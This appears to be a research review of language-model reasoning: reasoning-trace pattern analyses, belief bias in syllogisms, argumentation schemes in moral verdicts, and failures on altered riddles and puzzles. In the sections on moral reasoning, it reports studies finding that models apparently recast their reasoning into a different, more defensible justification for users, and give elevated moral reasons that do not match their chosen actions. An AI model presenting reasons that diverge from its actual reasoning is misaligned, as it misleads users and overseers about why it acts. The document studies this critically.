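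The study applied LOT to 12 open models. When comparing Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B, the smallest and largest Qwen3 models in the study, LOT identified which model had written an unseen trace with 80–93% accuracy, depending on the set of problems, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy was lower for models closer in size. Some of the tests were small, since only a quarter of the 60 AIME questions were available for testing.

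LOT found some patterns that a general list of step types would probably miss. When given a set of mathematics problems, Seed-Coder, a model whose reasoning training used only programming problems, wrote a Python function to solve the problem 20% of the time. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus repeatedly checked the required format of its answer. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues, who used Bloom's levels as their categories instead, noticed similar repetition in the related model Phi-4-Reasoning. Chen, Mao and colleagues attribute this habit to training that rewards an answer only if a program can extract it.

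Running LOT five times on the same two models produced 93 patterns, which formed 17 groups. Most groups contained patterns from at least four of the runs, so the results do not depend much on chance. However, LOT is designed to find differences between models, so it can miss templates that both use equally often. It can also miss some differences, because it may stop once it has enough patterns to tell the models apart.

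### Editing the patterns in Qwen3's traces

Chen, Mao and colleagues also tested whether the patterns affect performance. On GPQA, Qwen3-32B more often checked whether a method suited the problem, while the smaller Qwen3 models tended to evaluate the same information repeatedly or switch between hypotheses. For each pattern, the researchers calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (correct traces divided by incorrect ones) with and without the pattern. For Qwen3-1.7B, checking a solution against the answer options had an odds ratio of 2.78.

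The larger model, Qwen3-32B, sometimes wrote out a molecule's structural formula, but its odds of answering correctly were lower when it did (odds ratio 0.43).

The researchers then changed the patterns. The models mostly ignored instructions about what to write in their reasoning, so the researchers had each smaller model summarise its finished trace as a list of steps. The model then added steps associated with correct answers, removed those associated with errors, expanded the edited list into a new trace and answered from that. Accuracy on GPQA rose by 3.3–5.7% for the 0.6B, 4B and 8B models. For Qwen3-1.7B it fell below the original level, because summarising and expanding the trace lowered accuracy a lot even without any edits.

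Traces expanded from edited summaries were more accurate than those expanded from unedited summaries for all four models, so the gain did not come from summarising alone. This is better evidence than the associations in the previous section that reasoning patterns affect answers. But editing also gave the model another chance to work on the problem, and adding a check against the answer options could introduce new content as well as a new form. A comparison with edits that added irrelevant patterns would help to separate these effects.

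### Many traces of one prompt

A model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so it can produce hundreds of different traces for the same prompt. To combine these traces into a graph, researchers can split them into short pieces and group the pieces that mean the same thing, such as "2 divides the product" and "so the product is even". Each group becomes a point in the graph, with an arrow to every group that directly follows it in at least one trace, so each trace is a path through the graph.

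If a grouping algorithm merges any two statements that resemble each other, a chain of small differences can put unrelated statements in the same group. Requiring each statement to resemble every other statement in its group prevents this.

A coarser graph shows strategies. A language model reads a sample of the traces and lists the strategies with typical keywords for each, and a program uses the keywords to mark where each strategy begins. For example, one strategy for counting the binary digits of the base-16 number 66666 is to convert it to the decimal number 419,430 and find the nearest powers of two. Another is to count four binary digits for each of the five 6s and remove the leading zero. Both give 19. Many traces alternate between the two, using one to check the other, so a change of strategy doesn't necessarily mean that the first one failed.

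Comparing one model's attempts at one problem in a graph avoids differences in difficulty and between models. If most incorrect traces pass through a point that correct ones avoid, that point is a good place to look for the error. But the graph cannot show whether a strategy recurs on other problems. To find out, researchers would have to match strategies between graphs, and a keyword list made for one problem may be useless for the next.

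### Phrasing or reasoning

The main worry about ReasonOps is that it groups steps by their phrasing rather than by their kind of reasoning. Some labels in the trace about integer roots support this worry. ReasonOps labels "Therefore, the possible integer roots are the factors of −14" as hypothesizing, although the step draws a conclusion. It labels the final conclusion, "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2", as qualifying.

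The same opening can also introduce different kinds of step. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" before the model has reached its answer, which usually reconsiders the reasoning, from one afterwards, which rechecks the result. Models can also use different words for similar steps. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B rarely writes "wait" but often begins sentences with "but" or "perhaps". ReasonOps could label these steps as qualifying or hypothesizing, and similar steps as backtracking when another model opens them with "wait".

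Models can also get better at reasoning without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 models that almost never wrote the word before they were trained with rewards for correct answers. Their accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of them still almost never used it. Counting "wait" would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

The model-identification result is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues' classifier correctly identified which of 12 models had produced a trace 79.9% of the time, with an AUC of 0.987 averaged over the models. The conference abstract of *ReasonOps* attributes this to the distribution of step types alone, but the full paper describes a classifier that also used 8,000 features from the text of the openings. Wording could account for much of the result. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025)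 found that a classifier could identify the source of a text almost as well after the researchers shuffled its words.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) labelled the links between steps, such as one inference leading to another, and found that traces grouped mainly by the kind of problem rather than by model. This suggests that the overall structure of a trace depends more on the task than on which model wrote it. The high AUC is consistent with this, since a classifier can learn to recognise models from differences much smaller than those between problems.

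Lee and colleagues respond to the worry that the groups may only reflect a model's phrasing. Their filters remove openings specific to one subject, but a model's favourite phrases can also be common words, which the filters may miss. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe the groups 30 times from different examples, and the descriptions of each group were more alike than descriptions of randomly mixed steps. This shows that the openings in a group have something in common, but it could still be their phrasing.

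Their best evidence comes from predicting correctness. The network given only the seven labels reached a within-problem AUC of 0.701, the same as a classifier that also had the text of the openings, so the exact phrases added nothing to this prediction. But the labels come from the phrases, and they may help the network identify the stronger models.

Using more of the text does not necessarily separate traces by strategy. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) clustered 2,000 traces by the words and word pairs they contained, after a language model had labelled the strategies in them. The clusters overlapped heavily and followed recurring vocabulary, such as "clause frequency" and "positive", rather than the strategies.

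A more direct test changes the wording and the method separately. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) did this for clusters of activations. Asking for a different approach moved 60–96% of cases to another cluster, depending on the model. Paraphrasing left 70–84% in their original cluster for seven of the eight models, but only 48% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose clusters evidently depended a good deal on wording. An equivalent test of ReasonOps would rewrite the openings of the steps in a trace and leave the rest unchanged. Any step whose new opening belonged to a different group would get a different label, because the program labels each step using only its opening.

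## The same argument form with different content

Researchers can keep an argument form fixed and change the content of the problem, rather than the wording of a model's reasoning, to check whether the model's judgement changes. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. This depends only on the argument's form, so the model's judgement of validity should not change with the content.

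Most of these studies use syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion made up of statements such as "all A are B" or "some A are not B". *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) includes this one: "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, because things that are not flowers, such as grass, also need water. The same form can lead to a false conclusion, as in "All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects." With nonsense words it becomes "All blargs are zimons; all glorps are zimons; so all glorps are blargs." Because these words have no meaning, a reader can judge only the form. A model that rejects the arguments about mice and glorps but accepts the one about roses is probably relying on facts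 about roses.

The content effect is a model's accuracy on arguments where belief and logic agree, minus its accuracy on arguments where they conflict. They agree when a valid argument has a believable conclusion or an invalid one has an unbelievable conclusion, as in the argument about mice. They conflict in the argument about roses, and in a valid argument with a false conclusion, such as "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk." A model that gets 95% right where belief and logic agree and 75% where they conflict has a content effect of 20 percentage points. Psychologists call the effect belief bias when the believability of the conclusion causes it. Random guessing would also produce an effect of zero, so a zero effect alone doesn't show good reasoning.

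### People and earlier models

In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with five models, including versions of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using new problems written so that the models would not have seen them in training.

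Both people and models judged syllogisms more accurately when belief supported the correct answer. Most of the effect came from believable conclusions, which both tended to accept whether or not the argument was valid. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of most people and models depended more on whether the argument was valid.

The effect was larger on harder tasks. On the easiest, which used openings such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", content made no significant difference to accuracy. The hardest was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the solver must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule, but many people choose 3 instead of 7. They do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least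 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Lampinen and colleagues found that people and three of the models did better with realistic rules, with weaker evidence for the other two models.

### Conversion and atmosphere errors

Some errors come from the form of the statements, regardless of their content. In *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2024) labelled two such errors in NeuBAROCO, their collection of English and Japanese syllogisms.

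A conversion error swaps the terms of a statement when the swapped version does not follow from the original. "All students who score above 90 get an A" does not mean that all students with an A scored above 90, since the teacher may also give an A for 88. A solver who reads "all B are A" as "all A are B" will wrongly accept "All B are A; all B are C; so all A are C."

The atmosphere effect is a tendency to choose a conclusion that resembles the premises. "Some canines are pets; some pets are smart; so some canines are smart" sounds right because all three statements begin with "some". The argument is invalid because the smart pets could all be cats.

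A conversion error can look like belief bias. If a solver turns "All flowers need water" into "Everything that needs water is a flower", the argument about roses becomes valid. The nonsense version helps to separate the two explanations, because a solver who makes the conversion error should also accept the argument about glorps, while one influenced only by belief has no reason to.

In an English multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 chose the correct conclusion on 72.5% of problems when every statement fitted common beliefs, but on only 25% when at least one did not. GPT-4 scored 90% and 80%. In Japanese, the gap was only five points for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 did slightly better when a statement was unbelievable, as did the people in the comparison. Only 20 problems had an unbelievable statement, so one answer changes the score on those problems by five points.

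These gaps are not content effects in the sense defined above. Although belief and logic conflict in the argument about roses, Ozeki and colleagues would classify it as congruent with belief because all three of its statements are true.

They also asked models to translate each syllogism into logical notation or set theory before explaining their answer. They concluded that the main weakness was reasoning rather than translation. A model can therefore represent the form of an argument correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

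### The effect in recent models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten open models on syllogisms about categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. They calculated the content effect separately for valid and invalid arguments, then took the average:

content effect = ½ × [(valid, believable − valid, unbelievable) + (invalid, unbelievable − invalid, believable)]

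Each term is the accuracy on that group of arguments. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model but can write out its steps when asked:

| Argument | Conclusion | Belief and logic | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | Agree | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid | Unbelievable | Conflict | 60.9% | 93.1% |
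| Invalid | Unbelievable | Agree | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Invalid | Believable | Conflict | 67.5% | 86.6% |

Without written reasoning, the differences are 39.1 and 30.5 points, which average to a content effect of 34.8 points. With written reasoning, the content effect falls below 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, it falls from 21 points to less than 2.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the training text, in which valid arguments usually have true premises. A model that sees few valid arguments with false premises could learn to treat validity and truth as nearly the same. They did not test this explanation. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition that penalised content effects, cites work that located a circuit for syllogisms inside a model and work that tried to reduce the effect by altering activations.

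Calculating the effect separately for valid and invalid arguments matters because a model may favour one answer. A model that called every argument invalid would score 0% on both valid groups and 100% on both invalid groups, so its content effect would be zero.

Poddar and colleagues, who tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, instead pooled valid and invalid arguments. They also counted conclusions with nonsense words as unbelievable. The totals in their paper imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the "agree" group and 26% on the "conflict" group. That 52-point gap would look like a content effect even though belief had no influence on the answers.

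This problem explains their surprising result for Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model with an apparent effect of 28 points. It recognised only 43% of the valid arguments and almost never accepted an invalid one. These two rates alone would produce a gap of about 30 points, so the result is not evidence of belief bias. The small effects, such as 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, are easier to trust because those models were nearly perfect on both groups.

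GPT-5 also decides syllogisms so accurately that their content can make little difference to its score. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure*, a 2026 paper on neural networks for reliable reasoning, it decided 255 of 256 syllogisms (99.6%) correctly when they used ordinary words, and all 256 when long random symbols replaced the words.

Existing beliefs still strongly influence answers on some longer tasks. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise their conclusions when new information conflicts with what they already believe. Many of its problems used default rules, such as "birds fly", which hold unless there is an exception, such as penguins. Models showed a statistically significant bias towards the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. GPT-5.1's bias score was 0.94 for default rules but 0.25 for simpler problems about properties that members inherit from their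 category. The default-rule problems included conflicting sources and chains of exceptions over several turns, which may explain the difference. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. These results do not contradict the small effects on short syllogisms, because the tasks are different.

### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

Most everyday arguments are not valid in the logical sense. "A cardiologist says that this drug lowers blood pressure, so it probably does" is reasonable, although the cardiologist could be mistaken. Walton's argumentation schemes describe common forms of such arguments, which further information can defeat. The appeal to expert opinion has this form:

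- E is an expert in field F.
- E says that claim A, which belongs to field F, is true.
- So A is plausibly true.

Each scheme has a set of critical questions about the ways in which the argument could fail. For expert opinion, they are:

- Is E a credible expert?
- Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
- What did E say that implies A?
- Is E personally trustworthy?
- Do other experts agree?
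- What evidence does E have?

If the cardiologist says that a bridge is safe, the argument has the same form as the one about the drug, but it fails because bridges are outside the cardiologist's field. Accepting both claims equally readily would be a mistake. Judging expert testimony requires considering the content, unlike judging whether a syllogism is valid.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports experiments related to the question about evidence. They varied how sources described their methods and whether their statistics were possible. In three Claude models and Qwen3-32B, a source with dubious methods had almost no influence, but one with impossible statistics had about as much influence as one with valid statistics. The latter two differed by at most 0.03 on the paper's measure of influence, whether extended thinking was on or off. The models evidently responded to how sources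 described their methods but did not detect impossible statistics.

Identifying these arguments in ordinary text is difficult even for people. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) used Walton's schemes to help five people find arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion in 1,482 tweets. Agreement on whether a tweet contained one was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.516. Like Cohen's kappa, this measure corrects for chance agreement, but it can be used with more than two labellers.

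### Critical questions about moral verdicts

Walton's schemes can also help researchers examine moral reasoning when there is no agreed answer. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas without a clearly preferred action. Their method, published in September 2026, has four phases:

1. The model gives a verdict, and the researchers separate the reasoning before the verdict from the justification presented to the user.
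2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in each text and adapts its critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answers these questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the answers for whether their claims are acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. People resolve disagreements about whether an answer failed.

The judge chose from 13 schemes, with a longer list available if none fit. About 72% of the reasoning texts and 67% of the justifications used value-based practical reasoning, in which the speaker recommends an action because it serves a goal that their values support. An example is "Tell the patient the truth, because honesty matters and she needs the facts to choose a treatment." Argument from consequences was the next most common, at about 8% of the reasoning texts and 16% of the justifications.

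Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 to 0.89 for GPT-5.4. The answers were almost always relevant, and most failures came from insufficient support. Low-scoring answers contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps" but were not much shorter than high-scoring ones. Henselmans and colleagues point out that their scores cannot distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one.

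A model's reasoning and justification used the same scheme on 58–80% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. This suggests that models often change the form of their argument when they present it to a user. But value-based practical reasoning is so common that randomly paired labels would match about half the time. The study also does not measure how consistently Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigns schemes, so some apparent changes may be labelling errors.

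The shift towards consequences is harder to explain as random error, because that scheme's share doubled from reasoning to justification. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models recast their reasons in a form easier to defend in a short answer. Their evidence about the original reasoning is incomplete, because they had only summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and had to exclude GPT-5.4 from this comparison, since OpenAI encrypts its reasoning.

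### Moral reasons and chosen actions

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, March 2026) classifies moral reasons by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six ranked stages instead of Walton's schemes. The lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle ones concern social expectations and rules, and the highest concern abstract principles such as universal rights. Thirteen models answered six dilemmas with three kinds of prompt, and other language models assigned the stages to their reasons.

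They classified 86% of the responses as stage 5 or 6, compared with about 20% for people. Every model averaged between 5.00 and 6.00, and Ministral 8B, the smallest, averaged 5.17. The average was 5.20 when the prompt asked for a direct answer, 5.48 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 5.61 when it told the model to answer as a moral philosopher. These differences were not statistically significant.

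Kasat and colleagues report an intraclass correlation above 0.90 and conclude that each model responds to different dilemmas in virtually the same way. But they treated the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters, so a high value means that models with higher stages on one dilemma also tend to have higher stages on the others, not that a model gives the same answer to all of them. The average stage did vary little between dilemmas, from 5.28 to 5.61, but responses at the same stage can still contain different arguments.

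The researchers also compared the stage of the stated reasons with the chosen action. The association was fairly strong overall (Cramér's V of 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), but some models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

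Kohlberg's stages describe reasons rather than actions, so such a gap is not necessarily a contradiction. In his best-known dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. He could refuse because he fears prison or because he believes everyone's property deserves respect. The result therefore depends on how the researchers assigned stages to actions. A model that argues for stealing the drug and then chooses not to would be clearer evidence of inconsistency.

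Kasat and colleagues think models learn this style of moral language when developers train them to give responses that people prefer. As evidence, they cite Qwen3-30B Coder, which had less of this training and, they say, scored at lower stages. Its moral vocabulary was sparser, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of the general-purpose Qwen3-32B.

### A general rule or a style of justification

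Accuracy on syllogisms helps show whether a recurring argument form reflects a general rule that determines the answer or only a style of justification added to it. Poddar and colleagues gave models each syllogism in four versions, using ordinary or nonsense words and putting the premises in either order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer to all four versions 98% of the time, and nearly all its answers were correct. A style of justification could not produce this result by itself, so the model's computation must depend on the logical form. The written explanation can still be wrong even when the answer is right, as it was for about 10% of GPT-5's correct decisions on syllogisms made of random symbols.

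Some models also use logical terms to justify an answer that is based on whether the conclusion is believable. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that had to reason step by step about an invalid argument for the conclusion "No birds are cows" and called the argument "a classic example of a valid deductive argument". This is consistent with the results for Qwen2.5-32B, which accepted 13% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions even when it wrote out its reasoning.

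Researchers cannot check accuracy in the same way on moral dilemmas that have no agreed answers. Henselmans and colleagues argue that a model that only imitated moral reasoning would fail when questioned about the steps of its argument, and the models they tested mostly did not fail. But each model defended its verdict after giving it, and a model skilled at justification could defend a verdict it had reached for other reasons.

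A better test would change a fact that matters to the stated reason. If a model recommends telling a patient the truth because she needs the facts to choose a treatment, researchers could rewrite the case so that she has no choice to make, then see whether the verdict or the reason changes. Kasat and colleagues propose pairs of dilemmas in which the response with the most impressive moral language conflicts with the logically correct action. They expect a model that has learned only the style to choose the action that goes with the impressive language.

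## Familiar problems changed so that the usual solution fails

The studies of syllogisms change an argument's content but keep its form, so the correct judgement stays the same. Researchers test for remembered solutions by keeping the appearance of a familiar problem and changing a detail so that the usual solution no longer works, as Luchins did with the jars for which B − A − 2C gives the wrong amount. His participants needed practice problems before that test. A language model may need neither practice nor misleading worked examples in the prompt, because its training text already contains many copies of famous riddles with their answers.

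### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two problems that look almost alike but require different reasoning or different answers. In one old riddle, somebody trapped in a room must choose between three doors, which lead to a fire, an assassin and a lion that has not eaten in three years. The lion's door is safest because the lion must be dead. Fascendini and colleagues changed the riddle so that the first door is safest, because it leads to an empty room and the lion has gone only three days without food.

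A model that still chooses the third door, with the explanation that the lion has starved, has repeated the solution to the familiar riddle. Choosing the assassin is also an error, but the familiar riddle does not account for it.

A low score on altered problems is not enough to show that a model relies on templates, because an altered problem may be harder than the original or its wording may allow more than one answer. An error is evidence of template reliance only if it reproduces the original problem's solution or method. The evidence is stronger if the same model can solve a problem that has the same logic as the altered one but does not resemble a famous problem, because this rules out a lack of ability.

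Checking the method as well as the answer also detects harmless uses of an old method, where it still gives the right answer to a changed problem, as B − A − 2C does with jars of 23, 49 and 3.

### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In their version of the cowboy riddle, Sunday replaces Friday, and the cowboy stays one night and leaves on Monday.

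Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the 60 problems ten times, which gave 5,400 responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer was correct and whether the reading behind it was literal or inventive (based on wordplay or an unusual interpretation). A person independently labelled 240 responses and agreed well with these judgements (kappa 0.90–0.93 for correctness and 0.81–0.83 for the type of reading).

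The researchers also tested 100 people, who each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper with no time limit.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Correct answers, people | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Inventive readings, models | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| Inventive readings, people | 63.3% | 11.6% |

The models did much better on the original riddles, and people did much better on the altered ones. The models used an inventive reading in 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles. People's errors on the original riddles were more mixed, with 57.6% involving a literal reading.

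Answers labelled as inventive readings include both remembered solutions and new wordplay. For example, one riddle in the set is "Feed me I live, give me water I die", and the answer is fire. In the altered version, water makes the thing thrive, so the answer is a plant or another living thing. A model that answers "fire" to the altered version has repeated the remembered solution. The 90.8% figure therefore shows that models tend to look for a trick in anything that resembles a riddle, but not how often they gave the old answer.

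Fascendini and colleagues also accepted some inventive answers to altered riddles. For example, they counted "The horse is named Sunday, and he left on Monday" as correct because the explanation, though strange, fits the facts. They had planned to accept only the intended answers, but decided after reading the responses that this was too strict. The models were less accurate on the altered riddles than on the originals under both rules.

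The comparison with people needs more caution because the study compares models that remember many of the riddles with people who mostly do not. The researchers excluded eight responses from people who already knew the riddle, and most of the remaining participants had presumably never seen the riddles they were given, so they had no old solution to repeat. The water-jar experiments suggest that people who knew all 30 riddles by heart might also give some of the old answers.

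Models also differed greatly on the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 97.7% of the original riddles correctly and 34.6% of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96.0% of the originals correctly and 86.0% of the altered ones, and it used an inventive reading on only about 3% of the altered riddles.

Fascendini and colleagues state that they obtained all of these results without extended reasoning. They switched it off for Qwen3.5 and left the other eight models on their default settings.

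### What a model remembers of the original

To test whether memorization explains the errors, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words in each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They chose 40% after a pilot because the first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, and the first 60% left little to complete except a stock question such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess.

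Each riddle continuation received a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words it shared, in the same order, with the real text. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the 30 riddles almost exactly, while Qwen3.5 reproduced only one that closely. All nine models could complete the riddle about an echo that speaks without a mouth.

When models recalled a riddle better, they were more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. Multiplying the odds by 0.76 lowers a 50% chance of solving the altered riddle to about 43%.

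Models did worse on the riddles they remembered best, which is better evidence that they reuse remembered solutions than the accuracy figures are. If they were simply bad at literal questions, there would be no obvious reason for this pattern. The analysis also accounted for differences in model ability and riddle difficulty. The result is still a correlation, because nobody controlled which riddles each model memorised. The riddles that models know best may also be the ones that look most like riddles, and that could explain the errors instead.

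Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved far more of the altered ones, so a model that has memorized a solution will not necessarily use it.

### Trivial puzzles in old and new wording

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, altered 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The question is whether all the chameleons can become the same colour.

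If a group has 13, 15 and 17 chameleons of three colours, and two chameleons of different colours both change to the third colour when they meet, the group can never become all one colour. Each meeting reduces two of the counts by 1 and increases the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the other two counts must both reach 0, which is possible only if they differ by a multiple of 3 at the start. The starting counts differ by 2, 2 and 4.

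The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon.

All ten models scored lower on the trivial puzzles than on the originals. The gap was smallest for o3, which fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, and largest for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell from 79.4% to 17.5%.

Four people then read the solutions from eight of the models and looked for material from the original puzzle. OpenAI's o1 got 39 of the trivial puzzles wrong. In 22 of them it gave almost exactly the original puzzle's solution, and in 10 more it included other material from the original, such as an assumption that applied only there. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 wrong, giving the original solution in 20 and including other material from the original in 10. Most of these two models' errors therefore meet the stricter test for template reliance.

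In the chameleon problem, o1 used the old method and reached the correct answer with an incomplete argument. It looked for the contradiction that makes the original impossible, found none, and concluded that the chameleons could all become maroon. But failing to prove something impossible does not prove that it is possible, and o1 never described the meetings that would make this happen.

Malek and colleagues also tested whether the models could solve the trivial problems when the wording was unfamiliar. For 64 of the puzzles, they had language models write a version with the same logic in a new setting, then checked the results and edited some. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third.

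| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better with the new wording, although the logic was the same, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle must account for some of the errors. o3's gain of five points is about three puzzles, which is too few to mean much.

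The resemblance explains only part of o1's lower score on the trivial versions. The score fell 27 points from the originals, and the new wording recovered only 9 of them. Some of the remaining 18 points may be due to a broader template, since a model might recognise the chameleon puzzle even when it is about football fans. Unclear problems or ordinary errors may also contribute.

### Variants with more than one reading

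Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and gave them to eleven models. They describe the models' accuracy on the unaltered puzzles as near-perfect. On the variants, the best of the six closed models was o3, with 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%. The five open models, all small, scored between 22.1% (Mistral) and 49.7% (Qwen).

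In one variant of the riddle about the three doors, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained shooters with loaded guns and a room of lions that have not eaten in three days. One model's answer was the lions, on the grounds that after three days they would be dead or extremely weak. This answer keeps the old solution and supports it with a false claim about lions.

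Other errors are harder to interpret. In a well-known puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random and walk along an edge. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. The variant reads "All the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the intended answer is 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 3/4.

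This is the old answer, but the changed sentence makes little sense, because an ant that has to go clockwise can't pick a direction at random. According to one model's explanation, it had interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Many people would probably also read the sentence as a mistake.

In another variant, a man calls his dog from across a river, and the dog crosses without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The intended answer is that the dog is bald. A frozen river would also explain this, although the variant is set on a hot, rainy day. A model that suggests ice misses the intended answer, but it may not be repeating a memorized one.

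Mukhopadhyay and colleagues revised puzzles when a model found an unintended but valid answer, though these examples suggest that some ambiguity remained. They also classified the errors in individual steps, using categories such as "unsupported assumption" and "insufficient evidence". None of the categories identifies reuse of the original puzzle's solution. The accuracy figures therefore show that the variants are difficult for these models, but not how many of the errors came from memory.

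The researchers also prompted models to read the problem twice, avoid memorised solutions and unstated assumptions, and check the answer against the question. This raised the accuracy of the open models by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. Since the prompt combined several instructions, the one against memorised solutions may have contributed little to the gain.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

A long trace gives a model more opportunity both to detect that a problem differs from the familiar one and to generate reasons to dismiss the difference.

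Reasoning models did comparatively well on the variants in *PHANTOM RECALL*. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o did not, and GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 did not. But longer reasoning is only one of the differences between the two models, so this comparison doesn't establish that it caused the gap. The same limitation applies to the high scores of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on the trivial puzzles.

Jang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running some models both with and without long reasoning. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, has 164 altered problems: 34 from the AIME mathematics competition, 50 from the MATH500 set of mathematics problems, and 80 variants of ten well-known logic puzzles. The table gives each model's accuracy over all its attempts, first without long reasoning and then with it.

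| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43% → 30% | 47% → 31% | 68% → 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 43% → 21% | 54% → 23% | 65% → 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% → 47% | 36% → 32% | 73% → 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% → 46% | 50% → 48% | 66% → 66% |

Long reasoning lowered the accuracy of both Qwen3 models considerably on all three sets. It lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy mainly on the puzzles and made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The harm therefore seems to depend on the model.

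In the Fibonacci rabbit problem, each pair of rabbits keeps producing new pairs, and the task is to calculate how quickly the population grows. In an altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model answered this correctly without long reasoning. With long reasoning, it rejected that answer as too trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual growth. Another problem included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which a model dismissed as a typo.

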